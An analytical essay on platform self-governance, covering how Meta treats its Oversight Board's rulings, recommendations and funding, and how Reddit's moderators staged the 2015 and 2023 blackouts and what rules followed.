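Two months after the ruling, Meta refused to suspend Hun Sen's accounts. It said that doing so "outside our regular enforcement framework" would not fit its policies, according to JURIST's *Meta refuses to suspend Facebook account of former Cambodia PM Hun Sen* (2023). The Board had also asked Meta to extend its policy on restricting public figures during unrest to cover citizens under continuing threat from their own government. Meta answered in *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* that it would take "no further action" because it had not meant the policy for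 such a situation.

The suspension mattered far more than the video, which was almost six months old, because a suspension would have covered the July election. Hun Sen's party won that election easily after the authorities barred the opposition from competing. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board’s advice to suspend Hun Sen’s Facebook account* reports that Cambodia's government responded to Meta's refusal by letting the company keep operating there, and that it banned the Board's 22 members from the country.

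The Board could rule on Trump's suspension but only recommend one for Hun Sen, most likely because of what Meta had put before it. Facebook had already suspended Trump and asked the Board to review that penalty. Meta had imposed no penalty on Hun Sen's account, and his case was about a video. The charter lets Meta submit questions that go beyond whether a post stays up, but a user's appeal has to be about a particular piece of content. Meta therefore largely decides when the Board can rule on an account.

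The Board first reviewed a permanent ban in June 2026 and, as before, did so only because Meta had asked. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the five posts Meta submitted showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta had missed both until she complained to people she knew inside the company. The Board ruled 135 days after announcing the case, agreeing with the ban and the removal of all five posts.

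The Board was much less happy with how Meta bans people in general. According to one of Meta's help pages, a 30-day restriction on posting followed five strikes (marks against an account for breaking a rule), but according to another it followed ten. On Instagram, the only step short of a permanent ban was a block on live broadcasts, which many people never make. Meta had imposed that block on this account ten times, to no effect. The Board set out principles for fairer treatment but made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot.

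More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Most were users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought Meta had made a mistake. Many said Meta had banned them for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted none. The Board has received such complaints since 2020 but still has no authority to hear them as appeals, and a banned user may not meet the requirement to have an active account when appealing. Meta itself referred the ban that the Board did review, and the Board received no statement from the banned man.

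Because the Board sided with Meta, the case leaves open whether Meta would give back an account that it wanted to keep closed.

### Experts or elected users

Users could in principle elect some or all of the Board's members, but the low turnout in Facebook's votes is a strong argument against it. If turnout were that low again, any well-organised group could choose the members. A ruling party that can mobilise crowds to attack its opponents could presumably also get them to vote. Elected members would also have a reason to avoid defending unpopular posts, which most need defending. The co-chairs stress that they protect users however inconvenient the users' views are, and that Meta cannot fire them for a decision.

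Many of the cases also call for expertise. Iranian protesters chanted a slogan about their supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that translates literally as "death to Khamenei". The Board judged that in context it meant "down with Khamenei" and was not a threat, and Meta accepted this. A panel with time to consult linguists is likely to answer that kind of question better than a million people clicking a button. Douek (2024) criticizes the Board in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* but credits it with meaningful independence.

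Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the Board's creation, is less sure about its independence. She told Platformer that the way Meta funds the Board makes it less willing to challenge the company, because for many members the job is "a very nice paycheck". She reluctantly gave the Board a C, but still thinks the project was worth doing, chiefly because campaigners and governments can now make their case in public, where they once needed a contact inside Facebook to be heard. The users for whom the Board acts have no way to rate it themselves, and most of them probably don't know it exists, according to Platformer.

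The argument for relying on experts is also weaker on some questions than on others. Human rights law can help settle whether a threat is real, but it is much less help in judging how much nudity or swearing people want to see, because that is a matter of taste and a law professor's taste counts no more than anyone else's.

An elected Board might have taken up account bans years earlier, since users had complained about them from the start. But it would have achieved little under the present charter, which gives users no right to appeal a ban and which nobody can amend without Meta's agreement.

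## What Meta did with the Board's recommendations and its budget

The Oversight Board rules on only a few dozen posts a year, so most of its influence has to come from its recommendations, which Meta may reject. Meta had answered 326 of them by the end of 2025. It says it has agreed to or is considering four in five, but much of that work is unfinished, and some of what Meta calls complete falls short of what the Board asked for. Meta has also cut the Board's budget and told its members that it may stop funding the Board after 2028.

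### How a recommendation travels

The Board attaches recommendations to its rulings on posts and to the opinions it gives when Meta asks a general question. Each one then goes through five steps:

1. The Board publishes the recommendation, usually with a test for when it will count as carried out.
2. Meta answers in public within 60 days. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026) lists five possible answers: "implementing in full", "implementing in part", "assessing feasibility", "work Meta already does" and "no further action", which means no.
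3. The Board grades the answer. According to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, a "comprehensive" answer deals with every part of the recommendation, gives a timeline and commits Meta to action.
4. Meta reports on its progress, now twice a year, until it marks the recommendation "complete" or announces that it will give no further updates.
5. The Board makes its own assessment, which separates work that published information confirms from work that Meta has only reported.

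In its first year the Board did little more than note whether Meta had agreed to its recommendations. *Burden of Proof*, a 2024 paper by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues on the Board's staff, describes what could go wrong. In 2021 the Board asked Meta to publish a report on how it had enforced its rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta replied that it would keep looking for ways to communicate how well it was fighting misinformation about COVID-19, which is a different subject. The staff accept part of the blame, because the Board had combined several requests in one recommendation and had not said what would satisfy it. The Board now tries to ask for one change at a time and discusses with Meta what its recommendations mean.

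Meta's answers have improved since then, but by December 2023 the Board had graded 53% of Meta's first answers only "somewhat comprehensive" because they gave no timeline.

### What the percentages count

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. In mid-2022, the figure was 73% (Meta, 2022).

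Meta commits to very little when it says it is exploring a recommendation's feasibility. On 8 May 2026 it answered seven of the Board's recommendations, mostly about AI-generated content. It agreed to three in part, listed two as "assessing feasibility", said it was already doing one and refused one. It accepted none in full, but five of the seven (71%) would count towards its headline figure, which includes partial agreements and feasibility assessments.

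The Board's own figure also seems too high. In its five-year review, the Oversight Board wrote that Meta had "implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives an almost identical figure, 74% of 317, but for recommendations "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The 75% probably comes from the same kind of count, in which case many of those recommendations had not been implemented.

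The staff paper has the most useful breakdown, though it dates from December 2023, when the Board had issued 242 recommendations. Published information showed that Meta had carried out 17% of them fully and 10% partly. Meta had reported progress on another 33%. It said that it had finished or was already doing the work for a further 19%, but had published nothing to confirm this. These groups total 79%, close to the figures that Meta and the Board now use, but the Board could confirm only about a third of that total.

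| Who counted | When | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mid-2022 | 73% | Recommendations Meta had agreed to or was exploring |
| Shiffman and colleagues | December 2023 | 27% of 242 | Full or partial implementation that the Board could confirm |
| Oversight Board | 2024 annual report | 74% of 317 | Work finished, in progress or, according to Meta, already under way |
| Meta | End of 2025 | 80% of 326 | Recommendations Meta had agreed to or was exploring |

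The 27% is probably too low today, since Meta has had almost three more years to finish what it had started. It may have been too low even then. Meta had presumably done some work that the Board did not confirm, because the Board asks for strong evidence and Meta is often reluctant to share internal data.

In the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta lists the recommendations it was still working on or had just closed. Some of the 89 entries combine several similar recommendations. Meta marked 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term, and said it would give no further updates on the other two. Changes to the content rules had advanced least, with six of 43 entries complete. These figures leave out everything Meta closed in earlier years, so they don't give an overall completion rate, but they do show how much of the 80% is still only planned.

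Even when Meta marks a recommendation "complete", it may have done only part of what the Board wanted and stopped there. One such recommendation concerned CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts until Meta replaced it with its Content Library. The Board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. It asked Meta for a list of those users and their waiting times, showing that at least 75% had got access within three weeks. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It described its new application portal and marked the recommendation complete. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold names, but Meta could have published the waiting times without them.

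The Board had also asked for a survey to check whether at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the new tool. Meta marked that recommendation complete too, citing its conversations with users and a public list of software updates, but it mentioned no survey.

### Two reforms and a refusal

Some recommendations have changed what happens on the platforms. A whistleblower revealed that Meta ran a system called cross-check, which gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Posts that broke the rules stayed up for days or months while they waited for this review, including the period when most people were likely to see them. The Board made 32 recommendations about the system, and one of the most important was to clear the backlog. Meta later told the Board that, for 90% of the review tasks created in the first half of 2023, it took 96% less time to reach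 a result than in the previous six months. That is a large improvement, though the figure comes from Meta and leaves out a tenth of the tasks, which may include the slowest.

The other reform concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". Meta removed more posts because of this word than because of any other. The company assumed that anyone who used the word near the name of a person or group on its list of dangerous organisations was praising them, although people also use it in news reports and in mourning. In 2024 the Board advised Meta to stop removing such posts automatically, and Meta adopted most of this advice. The Board's data team then found that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed over 50,000 times had risen by 19.5%. The Board reports no comparison with similar words whose treatment Meta had not changed, so events in the news may explain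 some of the increase.

In May 2026, Meta refused the Board's recommendation to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, covering labels, records of where an image or video came from, and users' duty to disclose that they had used AI. Meta answered "no further action", a label it uses when a recommendation is not feasible or when it disagrees about how to reach the desired outcome. Writing a separate policy is plainly feasible, so Meta presumably disagreed. On the same day, it accepted related recommendations in part, including one to put invisible watermarks on content made with its own AI tools, so this refusal was a smaller loss for the Board than the one over Hun Sen's accounts.

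### Douek's objections

Douek credits the Board with achieving more than many critics expected. Early sceptics called it "toothless" and a sham. By 2024 it had brought about reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success, and had revealed parts of a moderation system that nobody outside Meta understood. But she thinks it has failed at some of its most important tasks.

Douek's first complaint is that the Board does not explain what it thinks free speech on a private platform is for. With its experts, money and plenty of cases, the Board is unusually well placed to work out how human rights principles written for governments should apply to a company that makes millions of decisions a day. Douek finds that it cites human rights law without doing much of that work, which makes its rulings hard to predict and leaves the public without a real justification for the rules.

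She also objects to how the Board measures its success. The Board tracks whether Meta carries out its decisions and recommendations, but not whether people are safer or better able to speak as a result.

Finally, Douek argues that the Board avoids the hardest questions. Meta created it to settle disputes the company did not want to settle alone, but in the most controversial cases the Board has often looked for the least controversial answer. The Trump ruling, which left Facebook to decide how long his suspension should last, fits this description.

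Douek blames incentives for much of this. The Board started with little public trust and no legal authority, so it needed journalists, academics and campaigners to take it seriously. They did, and newspapers report its rulings much as they report a court's, while legal databases include them. The Board gained this acceptance without answering the hardest questions, and might have lost some of it by answering them. Douek concludes that calls for "more legitimate" oversight are too vague, because a body can win acceptance through careful procedure and still achieve little.

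The Board can partly answer the complaint about measurement. Shiffman and colleagues distinguish evidence that Meta made a change from evidence that the change helped, and the Board has asked for both. For example, it asked what share of users entitled to human review of their appeals received it. Meta often hesitated to share such data, citing privacy and security, and sometimes had never collected them. Public data from CrowdTangle were of limited use because they covered public pages and groups, while most of the Board's cases involved ordinary users' accounts. Even good figures on rule-breaking would not isolate the effect of one recommendation, since Meta changes many things at once.

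More figures have appeared since 2024. After Meta allowed the slogan "down with Khamenei", posts containing it rose by 29% across the same set of Instagram pages, groups and accounts. Meta also let people who broke a less serious rule for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson. Nearly 3 million users started the lesson over three months in early 2025, and more than 80% finished it. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) writes that the company now sends more specific notices to users whose posts it removed after government reports, and that the share who were notified rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

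These results concern users directly, which answers part of Douek's criticism, but they cover only a handful of more than 300 recommendations, and the Board and Meta chose which to publish. Most are counts of posts, notices or lessons, and none shows whether Meta now makes fewer wrong decisions, which is probably what users care about most. The Board asked Meta to publish regular data on the accuracy of its enforcement against violent threats, but Meta has not done so. Better statistics would not address Douek's other two complaints.

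### The overhaul of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta made some of the largest changes to its content rules since the Board began work. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on immigration and gender identity. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill or describe women as "household objects or property". Meta also stopped scanning for what it called less severe violations. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, the company would remove many kinds of rule-breaking posts only if a user reported them.

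Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta published no error rates to support this, though it may have been true, and the Board itself had often told Meta that it removed too much. According to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, Meta did not consult the Board about the changes, although it had asked for the Board's advice on other major policies. Zuckerberg reportedly led the push for the changes after meeting Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. Years earlier, Zuckerberg had justified creating the Board by saying that Facebook should not make so many decisions about speech and safety "on our own".

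The Board responded in April 2025 with its first rulings since the changes, which covered 11 cases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. The Board let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms, but ordered it to remove posts containing racist slurs. It also criticised Meta for announcing the overhaul "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and without saying whether it had studied the possible harm to people's rights. Meta welcomed the rulings that kept posts up but did not comment on those ordering removals.

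The Board made 17 recommendations along with its rulings. It asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBT people and people in poorer parts of the world, to reduce those risks and to report back every six months. It also asked Meta to delete the word "transgenderism" from its rules on hateful conduct. Meta answered in June 2025 that it was assessing the feasibility of these requests. Almost a year later, Meta still listed the same answer. A study of harms might well take a year to plan, but it's hard to see what Meta still has to assess before deleting one word. While Meta assesses these recommendations, they count towards the 80%.

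Meta had never agreed to ask the Board before changing its rules, so it broke no promise to the Board. The Board could order Meta to take down particular posts containing slurs, but it could not make Meta bring back fact-checkers or the scanning that had found such posts.

That April, Carozza, the co-chair, told Reuters the Board had no reason to think Meta had "soured" on it. Meta was still sending cases at the usual rate and said its funding commitment had not changed.

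### Who refills the trust

Meta gave the Board $130 million when it set it up and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. (Reuters had put the annual minimum at $35 million in its April 2025 report.)

Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026 and signaled that it would cut again in 2027 and 2028. Meta had told Board members that it might pay nothing after that, and staff expected another round of layoffs. The company was moving moderation from people to automated systems and saving money to build AI infrastructure. It had also begun to send the Board fewer cases and policy questions. Meta's spokesperson told Engadget that "nothing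 has changed" and that the company had already committed to funding the Board through 2028.

On 28 May 2026 the Board announced additional funding from Meta. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, wrote that the money would secure the Board's work through 2028 and that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases. He did not give the amount, but MediaPost, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, less than half of the annual minimum Meta had promised two years earlier. The Board will probably have to do less, even though the $13 million may not be its whole budget for 2028. Engadget had reported in April that Meta had already paid half of a reduced sum for that year.

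The irrevocable trust protects the Board from sudden retaliation. If a ruling angers Zuckerberg, the members and staff will still be paid that month, and probably for the next year or two. But this protection shrinks as the trust's money is spent, and nothing in the trust obliges Meta to replenish it. A promise of future payments protects the Board even less. The reported cut in 2026 fell within the three years covered by Meta's 2024 promise, and it is unclear how the cut could be consistent with that promise unless Meta had been paying more than the promised minimum.

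A Board member who starts a three-year term in mid-2026 would serve until mid-2029, months after the present funding runs out. Members who want the Board to survive therefore have a reason to keep Meta satisfied, even though Meta cannot dismiss them. No public evidence shows that this has changed a ruling, and the Board sharply rebuked Meta in 2025. But such pressure would be hard to detect, because it would probably affect which cases the Board picks and how much it asks of Meta.

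A large enough endowment would remove most of this pressure. If the trust spent 4% of its assets each year, it would need about $750 million to give the Board $30 million a year indefinitely. Meta had paid in a little over $280 million by April 2026, according to Engadget, and the Board has been spending that money. An endowed Board would still depend on Meta to supply information and obey its rulings, but Meta could no longer close it by letting its money run out.

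More clients would also help. In autumn 2025, the Board began talking to Meta about working with AI companies, some of which had privately shown interest. Board member Suzanne Nossel has argued that Anthropic's Claude needs the sort of oversight that the Board gives Meta. Such work would require changes to the Board's legal documents, which Meta must approve. Meta had not moved the process forward by late May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

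Meta has understandable reasons to hesitate. It has briefed Board members for years on the private workings of its moderation systems, and it now competes with the companies they would advise. But its hesitation exposes a weakness in the Board's design. The shared veto over charter changes was supposed to protect the Board from Meta, but it also lets Meta stop the Board from finding another source of income while reducing its own funding.

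Meta more readily agreed to an earlier change to the documents, which let the Board's trust fund a new organisation to mediate disputes over moderation in Europe. Users there have rights that don't depend on Meta choosing to grant them.

### A right to appeal that Meta did not create

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates how online platforms treat their users. Article 20 requires platforms to have an internal complaint system. Article 21 provides for *out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, which review content decisions that users dispute. Public authorities in the member states certify these bodies.

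In *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, Chu considers the European bodies a sounder model than the Oversight Board. Meta created the Board and can let its money run out. The European bodies have to meet conditions set by law, and Meta could not abolish the system. They also exist to settle users' disputes, whereas the Board looks for cases that raise wider questions. The European system is therefore more promising for somebody who simply wants a deleted post back.

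A legal basis ensures that a forum exists, but it does not by itself make its decisions binding or good. Chu points out that the European bodies have applied both national law and the platforms' own rules, and would like them to share one framework. She also thinks they should adopt some of the Board's practices, such as publishing full reasons, inviting public comments and recommending changes when many disputes have the same cause. A body that only settles disputes could restore thousands of posts one by one without changing the rule that led to their removal.

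European law has also helped bring about reporting that the Board asked for. In its Trump ruling of May 2021, the Board asked Facebook to publish the number of accounts and pages it restricts, with reasons, for every region and country. Meta marked this recommendation complete in the second half of 2025, pointing to the transparency reports it publishes under the Digital Services Act. Those reports cover the EU's member states. Meta said it would expand such reporting in line with its "priorities and regional obligations", so users elsewhere may have to wait until their own governments require it.

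## The Reddit moderators' protest of 2023 and the rule change that followed

In June 2023 volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 subreddits, the topic communities that make up Reddit, in protest at new charges for outside apps. They could do this without the company's permission because they controlled each subreddit's privacy setting. Reddit kept the charges and replaced some of the moderators who refused to reopen. In September 2024 it began requiring moderators to get staff approval before changing the setting. Unlike Facebook's voters and Meta's Oversight Board, who relied on a company's promise, Reddit's moderators had been promised nothing and relied on their ability to close subreddits.

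### Who runs Reddit

Reddit's employees, known as admins, set rules for the whole site, such as bans on terrorist content and child exploitation. Each subreddit can add stricter rules, such as a ban on swearing in a religious forum, according to Platformer's *What we’re learning from the Reddit blackout*. Unpaid moderators write these local rules, delete posts that break them and ban people. More than 60,000 moderators were active on an average day in December 2023, according to *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again* (Harding, 2025). Reddit had about 73 million daily users that year, or roughly 1,200 for every moderator.

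Members of a subreddit vote posts up or down, which affects how many people see them, but they don't elect the moderators. The first people to run a subreddit usually stay in charge and choose any new moderators. Members who dislike how it is run can complain, leave or start another subreddit.

Moderators have a much stronger say within a subreddit than the Oversight Board has at Meta, because they both write and apply the rules. But they have no formal say over Reddit's prices, apps or features.

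Moderators controlled their subreddit's "community type", which determines whether anyone can read it (public) or only approved people can (private). They also controlled a separate label that marks a subreddit as "not safe for work" (NSFW), meaning that it contains adult material. They could change either setting at any moment. Hardly anyone else notices if one support group goes private to keep out trolls, but thousands of moderators could also make their subreddits private on the same day.

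### The blackout of 2015

Reddit moderators first closed their subreddits in protest in July 2015, just after the company dismissed a popular employee. The protest closed 2,278 subreddits (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, *Reddit Rehab*, 2025). The moderators wanted better tools and better coordination with the company, and Reddit agreed to negotiate.

J. Nathan Matias, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, was already working with moderators when the 2015 blackout began. In *Going Dark* (2016), he studied why some subreddits joined and others did not. He collected data on 52,735 active subreddits, of which about 4% took part. He also interviewed 13 moderators and read hundreds of discussions and public statements, including many from subreddits that stayed open. He then posted possible explanations on Reddit, and moderators helped him turn them into statistical models that they considered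 fair.

*How do users take collective action against online platforms* (2016), Matias's own summary for the Social Media Collective, reports that subreddits were more likely to join if they had more moderators, if moderating them took more work or carried more risk, and if their moderators took part in "metareddits", subreddits about Reddit itself. Isolated subreddits were less likely to join, as were those whose moderators participated more in their own communities. These are correlations, but they suggest that moderators acted largely on grievances about their own work and drew one another into the protest.

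Matias judged that the protest succeeded, but any success was incomplete. In 2023, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wrote that Reddit had still not met requests for better moderation tools and accessibility features on phones.

### A price for outside apps

Many people used Reddit on their phones through apps made by outside developers. The first appeared in 2009, seven years before Reddit launched its own dedicated app. These apps relied on Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read the site and post to it. Access had been free, but on 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users.

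From 1 July, a registered program could make 100 free requests a minute, while larger users would pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Apollo, an iPhone app with about 900,000 daily users, would reportedly have owed $20 million a year, or about $22 per daily user. By Waltenberger and colleagues' figures, Reddit earned an average of $12.31 a year in advertising from each of its own daily users. Apollo's users were probably more active than most, which might justify some of the difference.

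Many moderators used the outside apps for their work because the official app lacked some of the tools they needed. They also spoke for blind users, who found several of these apps easier to navigate, according to Vice's *The Reddit protest is a battle for the soul*. The free tier covered most moderation bots, which remove spam or enforce a subreddit's rules, but moderators doubted it would last. *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024), a collection of pinned posts from 5,351 subreddits listed as participants, describes a fear that Reddit would later remove the old version of its website, which many users preferred.

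Reddit's main stated reason was that companies had trained large language models on its users' comments without paying, and chief executive Steve Huffman wanted them to pay. Reddit also cited its running costs and users' privacy. EFF found the privacy argument weak, because the free tier gave access to the same information in smaller quantities. It added that an API request usually puts no more load on a server than an ordinary page visit, and that AI companies could collect the same text from Reddit's web pages, though with more effort.

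The AI argument is a good reason to charge for bulk copying, but not to charge the same rate to apps that people use to read Reddit. Reddit could evidently tell the two apart, because it exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps. Its better argument for charging the other apps was that they used its servers without showing its advertisements. The company was unprofitable and preparing to sell shares to the public.

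### From blackout to reopening

Moderators planned the protest in private forums, direct messages and public posts. On 12 June almost 7,000 subreddits went private, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), whose researchers were running an experiment on Reddit that month. EFF counted over 8,000 at the peak, while du Plessis's *Community Autonomy and Centralised Governance* puts the peak at over 9,000. Techdirt's *Reddit Blackout Crashes The Site* (2023) lists r/funny, r/gaming, r/Music and r/science among the largest subreddits that took part.

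The site went down for a time. Reddit blamed "expected stability issues" caused by so many subreddits going private at once, according to Engadget's *Reddit policy changes make sitewide protests nearly impossible*. Traffic fell by only about 6.6% that week, according to an estimate that Platformer cites. Many people presumably found something else to read on Reddit, so the company could wait for the protest to end.

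Moderators originally planned to close their subreddits for two days, though some had pledged to stay closed until Reddit gave in. On 20 June, more than a third of the subreddits that had committed to the blackout were still private. Reddit could have reopened them itself, but instead it wrote to moderators and suggested that it would remove those who didn't reopen their subreddits.

Some moderators then reopened their subreddits in ways that were almost as inconvenient for Reddit as the closures. Moderators of several large subreddits, including r/videos and r/formula1, labelled them NSFW. Reddit hides NSFW subreddits from people who aren't logged in and doesn't run advertisements on them. Others allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver, or turned a video forum into a text-only one.

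Reddit carried out its threat to remove moderators of large subreddits who still refused to reopen them, and chose their replacements itself, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). Reddit said that keeping a subreddit locked broke its Moderator Code of Conduct. Closures continued on and off until the end of June, and the outside apps lost access on 1 July.

| What protesters wanted | What Reddit did |
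|---|---|
| Prices that commercial apps could afford | Kept its prices; Apollo, Sync, BaconReader and others closed |
| Access for blind users | Exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps, such as RedReader, "for the time being" |
| Tools for moderators | Kept the free tier for bots, but tools built into the closed apps disappeared |

Reddit probably didn't make either of its two partial concessions because of the blackout. The free tier was part of Reddit's plan, and EFF described the accessibility exemption as a recent offer when the blackout was barely a day old. The threat of a protest may have prompted that offer. Moderators kept some privileged access to the API, and a few users exploited this by opening empty subreddits to become moderators, then using the resulting access keys to keep their old apps working.

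### Why the larger protest failed

More than three times as many subreddits closed in 2023 as in 2015, but only the 2015 protest got the company to negotiate. *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) compares the two protests using computational methods and the ideas of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who explained social conflicts by people's positions relative to one another and the resources that come with those positions. It attributes both protests to growing tension as Reddit changed from a loosely organised niche site into a large company with standardised rules, and as its owners sought more control.

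This better explains why the conflict came back than why the moderators lost. The cost to Reddit of giving in probably mattered more to that outcome. In 2015 moderators asked for tools and better communication, which a small company could promise at little cost. In 2023 they asked Reddit to give up revenue just before it went public. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that closing the outside apps earned Reddit $16–18 million a year in extra advertising, because most of the apps' users moved to places where Reddit could show them ads. That was only about 2% of its 2023 revenue, but access to its data was worth much more. Reddit's later deals with companies training language models totaled over $200 million over three years.

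### Who left when the apps closed

Protesters had also warned that users would leave. Waltenberger and colleagues tested this by following 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits for six of the outside apps. They collected about 5.4 million comments that these people made across Reddit from January to November 2023, and compared the four months before the protest with four months after it.

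| Daily average | February–May | August–November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users in the sample | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by the sample | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| Active users in ten subreddits popular with the sample | 127,200 | 126,725 | Not significant |

The researchers conclude that 22% of the apps' users left for good because of the closure. That is probably too high, because some of the sample would have left anyway and the researchers had no comparison group of people who used the official app. On 30 June, the apps' last day, 331 people in the sample made their final comment, compared with about six on a normal day. Another 4% of the sample stopped over the next two weeks. These sudden departures are much easier to attribute to the closure, and together they make up less than 8% of the sample. The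 sample includes only people who cared enough about an app to post about it, so it leaves out those who only read.

For most people, switching to the official app was much easier than leaving Reddit. Lemmy, a rival without a central owner, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 between June and July, then fell back to around 32,000. In Hirschman's terms, the users' threat of exit was weak, and the moderators' threat was stronger only while they could keep other people out.

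### Whom the moderators represent

Huffman objected that moderators had no right to close communities on their members' behalf. In an NBC interview quoted by Platformer, he compared them to a "landed gentry" and said that "the people who get there first get to stay there". He argued that politicians have to win elections and shareholders can dismiss a business owner, but members cannot remove a moderator.

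He was right about how moderators get their positions, and some of the research supports him on the rest. Matias found that moderators who took part more in their own subreddits were less likely to join the 2015 blackout, which counts against the view that moderators represent their members. Waltenberger and colleagues argue that a fairly small group of moderators drove the 2023 protest, and that most users would not have noticed the new prices. But their activity data can't establish what users thought, because a person can oppose a decision and still use the site every day if there is nowhere better to go.

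Some moderators asked their members about closing. Du Plessis analysed 139 posts from nine subreddits and found that r/webdev and r/AskReddit, which had 49 million members, held votes on whether to close. The moderators of r/technology asked for opinions first. Some members were unconvinced, and one said that going dark for two days "isn't a protest, it's taking a break". Because du Plessis chose the posts for their relevance, they don't show how many of the 8,000 subreddits consulted their members. The votes had the same weakness as Facebook's, since the voters were self-selected.

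Moderators also have a claim that doesn't depend on representing anyone. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) describes them as constantly negotiating their position with their members, other moderators and the company. They do work that Reddit needs, so it seems reasonable that they should have some say over the tools they use. But when they closed a subreddit, they withheld other people's posts as well as their own labour. Huffman's objection would have been much weaker if they had left the subreddits open and simply stopped moderating, although members would have had to put up with the spam.

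Huffman said he was considering a rule that would make it easier for users to vote moderators out. That would have answered his objection, though at Facebook's levels of turnout an organised group could have taken over almost any subreddit. The rule Reddit introduced the following year gave the decision to its staff, whom members don't elect either.

### Permission to close

Since the end of September 2024, moderators have had to ask Reddit staff before making a public subreddit private or a private one public. Knobloch reports in *Reaction to protests* that the rule also covers changing the NSFW label, the other main tactic of the 2023 protest. Reddit said it would review requests within 24 hours. It automatically approves them for subreddits that have fewer than 5,000 members or are less than 30 days old. Moderators can still use a feature called "temporary events" to restrict posts and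 comments for up to seven days without asking.

Laura Nestler, Reddit's vice-president for community, openly connected the rule change with the protest, writing that moderators had used the setting "to break the platform and violate our rules". She also argued that people who join a public community should be able to rely on it staying public. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* quotes her as saying that when a subreddit goes private, even its members lose access. This is a fair point, particularly when a member has written hundreds of answers in a forum and suddenly can't read them.

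But the rule also applies to a subreddit whose members have voted overwhelmingly to close, so it does more than protect members from moderators who act alone. The exemption for small subreddits is practical, but it leaves moderators free to close only those whose absence would hardly affect Reddit. Nestler said that protest was still welcome unless it "crosses the line into harming redditors and Reddit". Moderators may therefore complain as much as they like, which Frey and Schneider call affective voice, but the company decides whether they may do anything that costs it money.

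Before announcing the rule, Reddit discussed it with moderators, who warned that people would see it as punishment for the protest. Nestler acknowledged this and said there would be no going back.

The moderators' power to close a subreddit had always been a feature of Reddit's software, and the company could remove it without anyone's agreement. Facebook, by contrast, had to hold a vote before it could abolish voting, and Meta cannot change the Oversight Board's charter alone. The power to close subreddits had given moderators real influence for years, perhaps more than Facebook's users ever had, but no contract or law protected it.

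Legal rights are harder for a company to remove. Matias mentions that volunteers who ran communities for AOL, the internet provider, had earlier sued over unpaid wages and settled for $15 million. Reddit's moderators might have no such claim, but Reddit could not cancel one by adding an approval form.

Moderators still have some leverage. Thousands of subreddits could use "temporary events" in the same week to stop new posts, although old posts would stay visible. Moderators can also stop working, and Reddit would then have to find replacements who know the subject and will work unpaid.

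### New limits in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Reddit announced that nobody could moderate more than five subreddits with over 100,000 monthly visitors each. Moderators had until 31 March 2026 to comply, after which Reddit would remove those still over the limit from the subreddits where they were least active. Moderators over the limit could apply for an exemption or stay on as advisers with view-only access. Reddit said the limit would affect 0.1% of active moderators. If there were still about 60,000 active moderators, that would be about 60 people, not the 600 given in Harding's article.

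*Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama* reports that Huffman defended the cap to all users that December, saying that "distinct communities require distinct leaders". Some users welcomed the cap because they thought a few "power mods" controlled too much of the site. One moderator who had to give up moderator positions told Harding that the cap was partly a punishment for past protests, but Reddit denied that it was judging any particular moderators. The cap probably makes another blackout harder to organise, because one person can no longer close a dozen large subreddits and because it weakens the ties between moderators, which Matias found helped to explain who joined the 2015 blackout.

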